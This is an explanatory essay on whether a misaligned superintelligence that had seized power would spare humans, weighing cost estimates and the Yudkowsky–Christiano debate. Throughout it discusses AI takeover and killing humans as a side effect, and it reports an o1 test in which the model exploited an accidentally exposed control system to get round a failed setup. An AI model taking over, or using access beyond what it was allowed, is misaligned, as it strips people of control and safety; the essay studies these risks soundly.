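# Whether a tiny terminal kindness toward humans would lead a superintelligence to spare them

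## What is the claim that a little kindness would be enough?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about what would happen to people if AIs with their own goals took control of the world. Some expect everyone to die because an AI far more capable than any human would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people could not survive the process. Others accept most of this argument but doubt that everyone would die. They point out that keeping humans alive might take less than a billionth of the resources such an AI could obtain. An AI that cared even very faintly about humans would give up that much, so humanity would probably survive. In this debate, slight kindness means being willing to devote a very small share of one's resources, such as a billionth or a trillionth, to what existing weaker beings want.

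Humans who survived on these terms would not regain power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes permanent disempowerment as a likely future, in which humans do not go extinct and may live well, but never hold more than a sliver of the universe. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still think an AI takeover would be a disaster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI and the argument's best-known defender, holds both views.

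### The argument in steps

1. Keeping humans alive would cost a superintelligence almost nothing.
2. An agent pays any cost that is smaller than the value it places on the result.
3. A misaligned AI would probably place some small value on human survival.
4. So a misaligned superintelligence would probably spare humans.

Keeping humans alive would take a small share of a superintelligence's resources only because it could acquire so many. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. *The Problem*, an essay on why such AI would be extremely dangerous, includes economic, scientific and military ability. In board games, programs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in running companies, designing machines and fighting wars. In time it could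 collect the energy of the whole Sun and spread to other stars.

The argument also assumes a takeover, since humans who still held power would not need to rely on anyone's kindness. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He excludes cases in which the AIs buy that power from humans and largely keep their side of the deal.

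Valuing a result means, almost by definition, being willing to give up anything worth less to you than that result. A driver who would give fifty cents to avoid running over a hedgehog will brake if braking costs ten cents in fuel and wear, but not if it means missing a flight. Let *c* be the share of its reachable resources that an AI would lose by sparing humans, and *v* the largest share it would give up to have them survive. The AI spares them when *v* > *c*.

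"Some small value" means *v* > 0 and "almost nothing" means *c* is tiny, but together they don't imply that *v* > *c*. If *c* is a billionth and *v* is a trillionth, people die. Defenders therefore need a claim about how likely *v* is to exceed *c*. Christiano made one in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Christiano wrote that with *c* this small, even tiny preferences would outweigh whatever an AI could gain by taking slightly more. He added that this holds for preferences in either direction, so *v* can also be negative, and an AI with a faint wish to be rid of humans would act on it as readily as one with a faint wish to keep them.

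### Caring, using and not caring

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. Such an AI could still care somewhat about people, just as a bookkeeper who embezzles from a firm might still feed the office cat. The whole case for slight kindness depends on this possibility. Greenblatt thinks that AIs misaligned enough to take over "might still care a bit about keeping humans alive".

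A commenter on Greenblatt's notes found this hard to believe. The commenter argued that a great deal of alignment work (the effort to give AIs the goals their developers intend) would have to go right to make an AI care about humans in a way that survived its becoming superintelligent, and that in that case there would probably have been no takeover. The objection has some force, because the argument depends on how kind AIs would be if they had already taken over, and those AIs are likely to be less kind than AIs in general. The objection is weaker if AIs can come to care about humans without anyone aiming for it, as Christiano thinks they can.

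The argument is about terminal concern, which means caring about something for its own sake, rather than instrumental concern, which means caring about it because it serves another goal. Soares illustrates the difference with horses. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, because most owners had kept them for the work they did. The horses still around after their economic use ended are there because some people care about horses for their own sake. Cows are still kept mostly for instrumental reasons, and Soares suspects that their population might collapse too once laboratories can grow meat.

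Slight kindness is a terminal concern, but an AI could also have instrumental reasons to keep people alive, for instance if another powerful party offered it something in return. Those reasons would not make the AI kind, and the people it kept might not live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being used. It argues that a mature superintelligence would have no such use for humans, and so no reason to treat them badly once it had decided to keep them, whatever its motive.

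An indifferent AI has neither motive, because its goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. A builder who pours a foundation over an anthill has nothing against the ants. Soares quotes a much-repeated line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they "are made of atoms which it can use for something else". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

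The two camps disagree less about this than their tone suggests. Greenblatt also expects that AIs with effectively all power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, if neither their own values nor anything outside them gave them a reason to keep humans alive. But he doesn't think such complete indifference is the most likely case.

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reason for not counting on a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out that it ought to be kind. According to this thesis, how good a mind is at reaching goals can vary independently of which goals it has. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can be equally skilled with locks. Soares points readers to the thesis when explaining why he doubts that an AI would care even a tiny bit. But the thesis alone isn't enough to justify that doubt, because it rules out only a guarantee that intelligent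 minds are kind and leaves open how often a particular way of making minds produces kind ones.

Those who expect some kindness base this on how developers train today's AIs. Language models learn first from a huge amount of human writing, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this, or a half-successful attempt at alignment, might leave an AI with roughly the attitude people would have toward a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them took very few resources and carried no risk. In the discussion below the essay, its author agrees that the argument fails without at least this minimal alignment.

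### The argument from a big universe

People often confuse the claim about kindness with the simpler claim that an AI would have no use for the Earth because the universe is so large. In a follow-up question-and-answer session, a host of the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't "blast off of the Earth and go somewhere more interesting" and leave people alone. Yudkowsky associates this argument especially with effective accelerationists, members of a loose online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

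This version is attractive because it doesn't require the AI to care about humans at all, but that is also why it fails. An AI that has plenty elsewhere doesn't thereby have a reason to leave something behind. Soares argues that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things on Earth, because it can take both. It only has to consider whether the energy on Earth is worth more than the effort of collecting it. Similarly, a farmer with ten thousand acres of wheat wouldn't leave the last acre unharvested just because the others are enough. She might leave it because she likes the larks that nest there, and she would barely notice the loss because her farm is so large.

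In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky criticizes the big-universe argument specifically. He writes that the size of the solar system can help humanity only if the AI cares about humanity and wants to preserve it. He then asks why, if someone could build that caring into an AI, the solar system would need to be large at all. It wouldn't need to be if the AI cared a lot, but size does matter if the AI cares very little, because the more resources the AI has, the smaller the share that human survival would take, and the less the AI would need to care about humans to spare them.

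Both sides have complained that the other changes the subject. When Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would not give up sunlight for no reason, people answered that the AIs would love humans like parents. He suspected that if he had started with parental love, they would have answered that the solar system is large. Christiano, on the other side, complained that Soares's 2023 post explained why an indifferent AI would kill people but did not address whether an AI would be indifferent. Soares replied that the post was only meant to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people, and he later added a note at the top saying so. In the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *Resources for Chapter 5* separates the two questions. It leaves "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" to the printed chapter and discusses the chance that an AI would care even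 a small amount.

### How the debate developed

In October 2022, Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness grew out of details of human ancestry and brains that an AI would not share. In 2023 he published *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, and Christiano replied at length under both. Yudkowsky published his essay about the Sun in September 2024. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greenblatt published his notes. The book claims that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone, according to 80,000 Hours in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

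These exchanges are heated partly because the participants disagree about what matters. Soares cares mainly about what becomes of the wider universe, and said he had not thought much about whether a few humans might survive somewhere in it. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. He argued that if the evidence does not support near-certain death, predicting it misleads people, much as climate activists would mislead them by saying that one missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denied misleading anyone, and guessed that most people would find on reflection that they care about more than their own circle. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, since a takeover would leave humans without power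 either way. He wrote the notes partly because he thought someone else's estimate of the deaths was much too low.

### What the argument depends on

The claim holds only if sparing humans would sacrifice as few resources as defenders believe. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. The AI's concern for humans must be strong enough to outweigh that gain and, separately, strong enough that the AI gets round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing their smallest and least demanding priorities.

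The two sides disagree most about where the concern would come from. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Christiano thinks minds are messy enough that a little concern could easily arise by accident.

Even an AI with real concern for others might direct it at the wrong beings. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants people to get what they want but counts nearly all living things equally as people. It builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

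Whether a little kindness would be enough also depends on the AI's circumstances. A superintelligence with no rivals could accept a short delay to spare the humans in its way. But if it were at war with other AIs, a delay of a few days might determine who gets the resources. Christiano considers such a war the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

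## How much would sparing humans cost a superintelligence?

A superintelligence that spared humans would give up some resources, such as sunlight, and would probably also lose time because it would have to expand more carefully. People usually quote the loss of sunlight, which can be calculated with simple geometry. But for an AI that intends to spread to other galaxies, the delay would be a far greater loss, and it is much harder to estimate.

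### Leaving the Earth its sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. A complete swarm around the Sun would leave the Earth dark and frozen unless the AI let some light through.

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is about 150 billion metres. The Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres. The Earth's share of the light is therefore the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

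π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A superintelligence that left a hole in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, according to Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun.

However, the Earth moves, so a hole in a fixed place would light it only briefly each year. A permanent gap would have to be a ring as wide as the Earth that followed the whole of its orbit. The ring's area is 2π*d* × 2*r*, so its share of the sphere is *r*/*d*, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is almost a hundred thousand times the cost of the hole. The AI could avoid most of this cost by steering collectors out of the way as the Earth passed behind them. (Both figures are for collectors about as far out as the Earth. The Sun is about a hundred times wider than the Earth, so a swarm close to it would need a wider opening, with more collectors farther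 out to catch the light that missed the planet.)

A gap would not help if the AI took the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the Sun is valuable mainly for its mass, because a machine's mass and energy limit how much computing it can do. The Sun contains almost all the mass within four light years of Earth. The essay predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and other machinery within 10,000 years.

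The Earth would then need artificial light, but this would take little fuel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could settle other galaxies, assumes that fusion turns about 0.4 percent of the fuel's mass into energy. At that rate, replacing all the Earth's sunlight for a billion years would use less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's mass as fuel. The larger difference is that the AI would have to build and maintain the lamps, whereas with a swarm it would only have to let some sunlight through to the Earth.

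All these figures are shares of one star's resources. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the stars a civilisation from Earth could ever reach give out a hundred billion billion times as much power as the Sun. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that total, so giving it up matters mainly to an AI that plans to stay in the solar system.

### Losing time

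An AI that plans to leave the solar system has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. The reachable universe is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to.

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, calculates its outer limit as a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume that disappears each year is three times the share of the radius: 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or about 1.8 parts in ten billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. In a year, about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion pass out of reach. Shorter and longer delays cost proportionally less and more:

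| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

These shares hardly depend on how fast the AI's spacecraft can travel. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that a given delay puts nearly the same proportion of them out of reach at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. The calculation assumes the standard theory that cosmic expansion will keep accelerating. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but the Sun has about five billion years left, so a one-year delay again wastes only about 2 parts in ten billion of the supply.

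In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, estimated that keeping people physically alive would delay it by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. A month's delay would lose 15 parts in a trillion and a year's 180, both well below a billionth. An AI willing to give up a billionth could wait about five and a half years, but one willing to give up only a trillionth could wait two days.

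The table also shows how little the gap in the swarm would delay an AI with such large ambitions. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards the whole reachable universe. An Earth-sized hole in the swarm would add about 10 millionths of a second to the time needed to collect that energy, and even the full ring would add only about one second.

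An AI might also choose to wait for its own reasons. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes that travel at 50 percent of the speed of light with fission engines, 80 percent with fusion and 99 percent with antimatter. The volume probes can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so the fusion probes could reach about four times as much as the fission probes. That improvement would be worth waiting millions of years for. If the AI was going to spend years perfecting its engines anyway, looking after the Earth in the meantime might not delay the launch.

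### Why rapid growth would kill people

Most of the delay would come from protecting the Earth from the AI's own industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Extra factories are of little use today without extra workers, but once factories can build robots to do the work, nearly all their output can go into building more factories. Using US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods.

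Better technology could make growth much faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series, Binder designs a solar power system that could double in ten days to a month. It is less certain that a whole economy could grow that fast, because robots and computer chips need long supply chains. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour, including the work of robots, could eventually double in days or weeks.

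At such rates the Earth would soon become too hot. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so an extra 1 percent of heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7 °C. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If that use doubled every year, waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 1 °C after seven years and 7 °C after ten. After fourteen years, the average surface temperature would be close to the boiling point of water, even without counting the heat that the extra water vapour would trap.

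This calculation applies to energy from nuclear reactors, fuels or collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the light they capture would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land. The panels in Binder's design are thin plastic films that robots unroll across the ground. Covering all the Earth's land with them would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, only nine doublings from today's energy use, and would leave no room for fields or forests.

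An AI in a hurry might also use the land itself. Greenblatt says industrial expansion could kill everyone, for example by boiling the oceans, dismantling living things for energy and material, or dismantling the whole planet.

Christiano considers this kind of damage much more important than the Dyson swarm and easier to believe in. The numbers support this view. Industry would make the Earth uninhabitable once its power use came close to the sunlight the planet receives, while a finished swarm would collect about two billion times as much. Humans would therefore need protection from industry long before the swarm cast any noticeable shade. That protection would also delay the AI more, by a month rather than the second or less it would lose by leaving a gap in the swarm.

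Counting the doublings of industry that the AI would give up provides a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the AI would otherwise let its waste heat grow to equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs before moving into space, but instead limits it to 1 percent of that sunlight. Its industry would then be a hundred times smaller at the time of the move and would need between six and seven doublings to catch up. If industry doubled every year, the AI would lose almost seven years, or slightly more than a billionth of the reachable universe. If it doubled every two weeks, the AI would lose about three months, or a twentieth of a billionth. The AI could shorten the delay by sending a few factories into space early and letting them multiply there, where their heat would not harm the Earth.

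Fast growth therefore makes the Earth more dangerous to live on, but it also means a superintelligence would give up less by protecting it. Christiano observes that if AI progress were as sudden as Soares and Yudkowsky tend to expect, the delay would be more like hours or days than months.

These are guesses about machines that nobody has designed. Denain and Ho (2026) complain in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become and hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build things like Dyson swarms. They know of only one public attempt to combine detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, which is Binder's work on solar power. But even rough guesses are enough to show that the AI would lose little by sparing humans. If Christiano's month turned out to be ten years, the AI would still lose less than two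 billionths of what it could reach.

### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

Greenblatt distinguishes three ways of keeping people alive. The one that takes the most resources is preserving the Earth, which means preventing catastrophic damage to the environment. He thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would also have to leave the planet intact, but the Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass and a far smaller share of the mass in the reachable universe.

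The AI could use fewer resources by keeping people in shelters while industry ruins everything outside. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. That is about 5 millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People in shelters would also need food, air and light, which take far more energy than their bodies use. But even a thousand times as much power would be only 2 parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. Building the shelters would probably be a bigger loss to the AI than running them, especially if it had to stop other work until everyone was inside.

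The AI might also want to guard the people it kept. Soares argues that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, since the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares may be right that killing people would be easier, but it would save a powerful AI very little, though the choice would be harder for an AI that had not yet secured its power.

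The option of Greenblatt's that uses the fewest resources is to keep people only as uploads, which are minds copied from brains and run on computers. Greenblatt suggests that this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or even less. Storage would take almost none of that. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one brain would fill about 100 terabytes, and they describe a diamond in which every atom stores one bit. About 130 grams of it could store such records for everyone alive. Copying eight billion brains would take longer than storing them, and two days of delay would use up the whole trillionth.

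Many people would not regard being uploaded as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. So the size of the AI's concern could determine how people survived, as well as whether they did. A concern of one part in a billion would probably be enough to preserve a living Earth, while one part in a trillion might be enough only for uploads.

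### Does taking energy early change the answer?

Soares argues that the energy in living things is worth more to an AI than its small amount suggests, because the AI could get it early. As he remembers it, burning all the life on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that the land receives from the Sun in a day. An AI could use this energy to think faster, design better machines or launch its probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that it would otherwise miss.

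If the AI already collected all the sunlight reaching the Earth, burning every living thing would give it at most ten extra days of energy. A ten-day head start is worth about 5 parts in a trillion of the reachable universe, or on average a twelfth of one galaxy. Once the AI had a complete swarm, it would get the same amount of energy from the Sun in less than a thousandth of a second.

Fuel could matter more at the beginning, when the AI had many furnaces but few collectors. Binder estimates that giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time of an automated economy from about one year to nearly two. But the AI could start with coal, oil and gas rather than forests and people. By the figures in Binder's technical series, those fuels hold at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon, more than ten times as much as all living things contain. Burning them would still wreck the climate, so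 an AI in a hurry could kill people even if it had no use for their bodies.

By Soares's figure, the energy in living things could be worth a third as much as the month's delay that Christiano expects. Christiano is therefore a little too dismissive when he calls that energy a rounding error compared with what a superintelligence would lose by keeping the Earth livable. But adding it would still leave the total loss far below a billionth.

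A very small share of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount of matter. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars, out of reach.

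## Why might an indifferent AI refuse even a tiny cost?

An AI that gave no weight to what happened to humans would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss to spare them. Yudkowsky made this case in his 2024 essay against the big-universe argument. He posted it on Twitter, and his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), republished it.

### Arnault's $77

Luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time. If he gave up the same share of it that an AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight, he would lose $77. He could send you that much without noticing, but he won't, because he has no wish for you to have it.

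Random generosity would not help much either. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money before the three billionth, and there are far more things than that he could buy. Similarly, an AI that carelessly left gaps in its swarm would have no reason to keep one lined up with the Earth.

Yudkowsky shows only that if *v*, the share an AI would give up for human survival, is zero, then the AI will not accept any cost *c* above zero. He does not try to show that *v* is zero. He remarks that developers can't make an AI care about humanity, but calls this "a different and longer argument".

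Arnault is an awkward example because, as commenters on the essay pointed out, he has given large sums to charity. One put the total at about $100 million. That is roughly 0.06 percent of his wealth, more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter said Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. According to that commenter, an earlier version used Bill Gates and acknowledged that he gives money away, though for his own purposes and not to you, but Yudkowsky dropped him because he expected people to fixate on the charity.

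The reply about Gates is correct, since donors choose where their money goes. But the example still counts against Yudkowsky in one respect, because Arnault evidently cares a little about some strangers, and Christiano expects only that much of AIs.

Another commenter argued that Arnault refuses you partly because so many other people could ask for the same thing. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion. By contrast, the commenter said, humans would be asking for only one Earth, and Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Someone replied with an imagined exchange in which people beg a future model, GPT-100, for their planet. GPT-100 answers that every GPT-99 would then want an Earth too, followed by every GPT-98, and asks whether humans set Africa aside for the other primates.

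Having made the first AIs might not make humans special to GPT-100, because it would have had a long line of makers, including many earlier AIs, and it says it is more impressed by whoever invented fire and language. How much competing requests matter depends on whether the AI judges each one separately or divides a fixed budget among them. If it judged them separately, it could grant a thousand requests for an Earth's worth of sunlight each and use less than a millionth of the Sun's output. If it divided a billionth of its resources among the thousand, each would get a trillionth, which might be enough only for uploads.

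Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. One commenter offered a different comparison, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year and Arnault takes it over against your will. He builds it up until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the original $77 so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, but accepted that a superintelligence might not. People generally think a former owner has some claim on what they lost, which gives Arnault a reason to agree. An indifferent AI would give that claim no weight, because the sunlight would be equally useful to it whoever had it before.

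### Why gains from trade don't protect the weaker side

Humans might offer the AI something in exchange for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, but he won't pay $77 if a shop sells the same cookie for less.

People who put their hopes in trade often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

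| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total time without trade | Total time with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both therefore gain if they exchange two buns for each hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. This saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

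Freedonia might save much more by invading Sylvania than by trading with it. Suppose the work is done at stoves, which cooks from either country can use. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of stove time, whereas taking Sylvania's stoves would give it another 50. Ricardo's principle only compares trading with being left alone, so it doesn't rule out that Freedonia would gain more by taking the stoves.

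*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, traces the problem to Ricardo's assumption that each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. In his original example, England and Portugal can each fall back on making their own cloth and wine. If England's ruler conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide the work efficiently, but he could keep everything the Portuguese produced and take their land too. Yudkowsky mentions the European settlement of the Americas, where native people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than native land.

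The wider the gap in ability between an AI and a person, the more the AI could gain by stealing instead of trading. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20, saving 10 joules. Seizing the energy the person used to make the video would gain the AI 10,000 joules, a thousand times as much and enough to make 500 videos. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was better than one in a thousand.

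In the same example, someone could starve despite the gains from trade. The AI will never give more than 20 joules for a video, because it can make one itself for that much. A person can gain from the exchange if they already own plenty of energy, but not if they have to buy 10,000 joules for every video. Yudkowsky makes this point with horses, which are not always worth the hay they need to stay alive. Owners sold many draft horses for meat once tractors could do their work, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012).

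The economics website Econlib offers a more hopeful view of human workers' prospects, at least while computing power is scarce enough that AIs have more valuable uses for it than doing work humans could do. But it too says that comparative advantage doesn't determine how humans and AIs would divide the gains.

Some people still think trade could help. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, objects to the common remark that AIs won't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, and nobody can get that work out of ants by robbing them. She argues that the only reason humans don't hire ants is that they can't communicate with them, whereas AIs will be able to talk to humans. Even a creature with no useful skills could accept payment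 for getting out of the way. But Grace concedes that humans will eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans. Humans would also have nowhere to go if the AI wanted the whole Earth, unlike ants, which can leave a kitchen for the garden.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that AIs would prefer trade because violence has drawbacks. People fight back, laws punish attackers, and other AIs might not trust one that had killed its neighbours. Even small drawbacks would deter an AI if it had less to gain from violence. The United States, for instance, could easily occupy Costa Rica but has little to gain by doing so. Others replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself.

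The commenter is right that killing people has to be worth the trouble, and by Christiano's estimate the AI would gain only about a month. But the heat from its industry could kill people even if it never attacked anyone. Most of the deterrents on the commenter's list also depend on humans, or AIs that respect human property, still having enough power to impose them. The commenter expected AIs to go on enforcing property rights, since any AI that helped rob humans might be robbed next. Another participant doubted this would last, because once AIs did all the work and humans lived off what they owned, the AIs would only need to agree among themselves to stop paying.

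### Would any AI want all the sunlight?

Even an AI with no concern for humans would leave Earth its sunlight if it wanted very little energy for itself. Yudkowsky therefore also has to show that at least one superintelligence would try to use nearly all the available energy.

Part of his case is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or another company would continue. They all want AIs that can cure cancer, and curing cancer takes a researcher who keeps trying after the first ideas fail.

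Yudkowsky's example is a security test of o1, then OpenAI's latest model. Testers asked it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had accidentally left open, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems, and the model had learned to look for another method when the obvious one failed.

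The test shows persistence in completing an assigned task, which is different from wanting more resources after the task is done. One commenter also doubted that the market favours AIs that will do anything to succeed, because businesses would rather buy an AI that explains why it can't do something than one that does it through an alarming trick.

Yudkowsky thinks that relentlessness comes with skill unless someone adds extra machinery to prevent it. He points to the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pawns tenaciously even though it has no emotions. A version that gave away a pawn or two once its win was secure would be more complicated to build. But other programs do ease off when they are winning. Commenters mentioned that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, often gave up points late in a game and won by the smallest possible margin. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex,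 takes longer than necessary to finish games it has already won, and its developers struggled to train it to stop. These programs were trained only to win, so they got no extra reward for winning faster or by more.

Skill therefore does not necessarily make an AI greedy, and what a developer rewards makes a difference. But this kind of slack would not reliably save anyone. AlphaGo gave away points only when it could still win without them, not to benefit its opponent. An AI that stopped at a millionth of the Sun's output would still have about two thousand times as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. If it built its first factories here, it could make the planet uninhabitable long before it reached that limit.

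Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI content with a good enough result would stay that way. Suppose an AI accepts any plan whose expected score is at least *t*. If any plan reaches *t*, the plan with the highest score does too, so the AI's goal doesn't rule out building a successor that maximises the score. Building one might even be the option that takes the AI the least effort, because the successor would do the remaining work.

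However, the AI does not have to choose a plan just because its goal permits it. Many modest plans might also reach *t*, and some would surely be less trouble than designing a new superintelligence. The danger is greater if the AI makes this choice many times over a long period. Even if it usually declined to build a relentless successor, any it did build would probably stay relentless.

Another of Yudkowsky's technical arguments concerns AIs with many goals, which he thinks current training might produce. Imagine an AI with a hundred goals whose overall satisfaction *U* depends on its energy *E*:

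*U*(*E*) = *u*₁(*E*) + *u*₂(*E*) + … + *u*₁₀₀(*E*)

Suppose ninety-nine of these goals have all the energy they can use, and one always benefits from a little more. The total then still rises with *E*, so the AI will keep collecting energy as long as it collects more than it uses in the process. Yudkowsky expects at least one goal to be like this, because a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort.

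This argument works if the AI adds its goals together and none of them favours leaving the energy alone. But it also lends some support to Christiano, who thinks messy minds could easily end up with a little kindness. If having a hundred goals makes it likely that one is insatiable, it also makes it more likely that one involves people. The second is less likely, because any particular goal is much more likely to benefit from extra energy than from human survival. However, a goal involving people could be extremely weak and still be enough to save them.

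Yudkowsky's argument requires only one greedy superintelligence, even if most are easygoing. He observes that some people stop working after they earn a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. He adds that a friend who seems unambitious has never had the chance to rule the universe, so nobody knows what he would do with it. But Musk hasn't taken everyone else's property, because other people would stop him. Easygoing AIs might likewise restrain a greedy one to protect their own energy supply. If they were indifferent to humans, though, they would have no reason to protect the Earth's supply.

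### The argument Yudkowsky didn't answer

Many readers agreed that superintelligences wouldn't spare the Earth if they didn't care about it, but thought Yudkowsky had argued against the wrong people. One commenter called the conclusion obvious and asked him to respond to Christiano, whose arguments Shulman accepts almost in full. The commenter argued that honest debate means answering a view's best advocates, and that writing thousands of words against people who misuse comparative advantage doesn't establish that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

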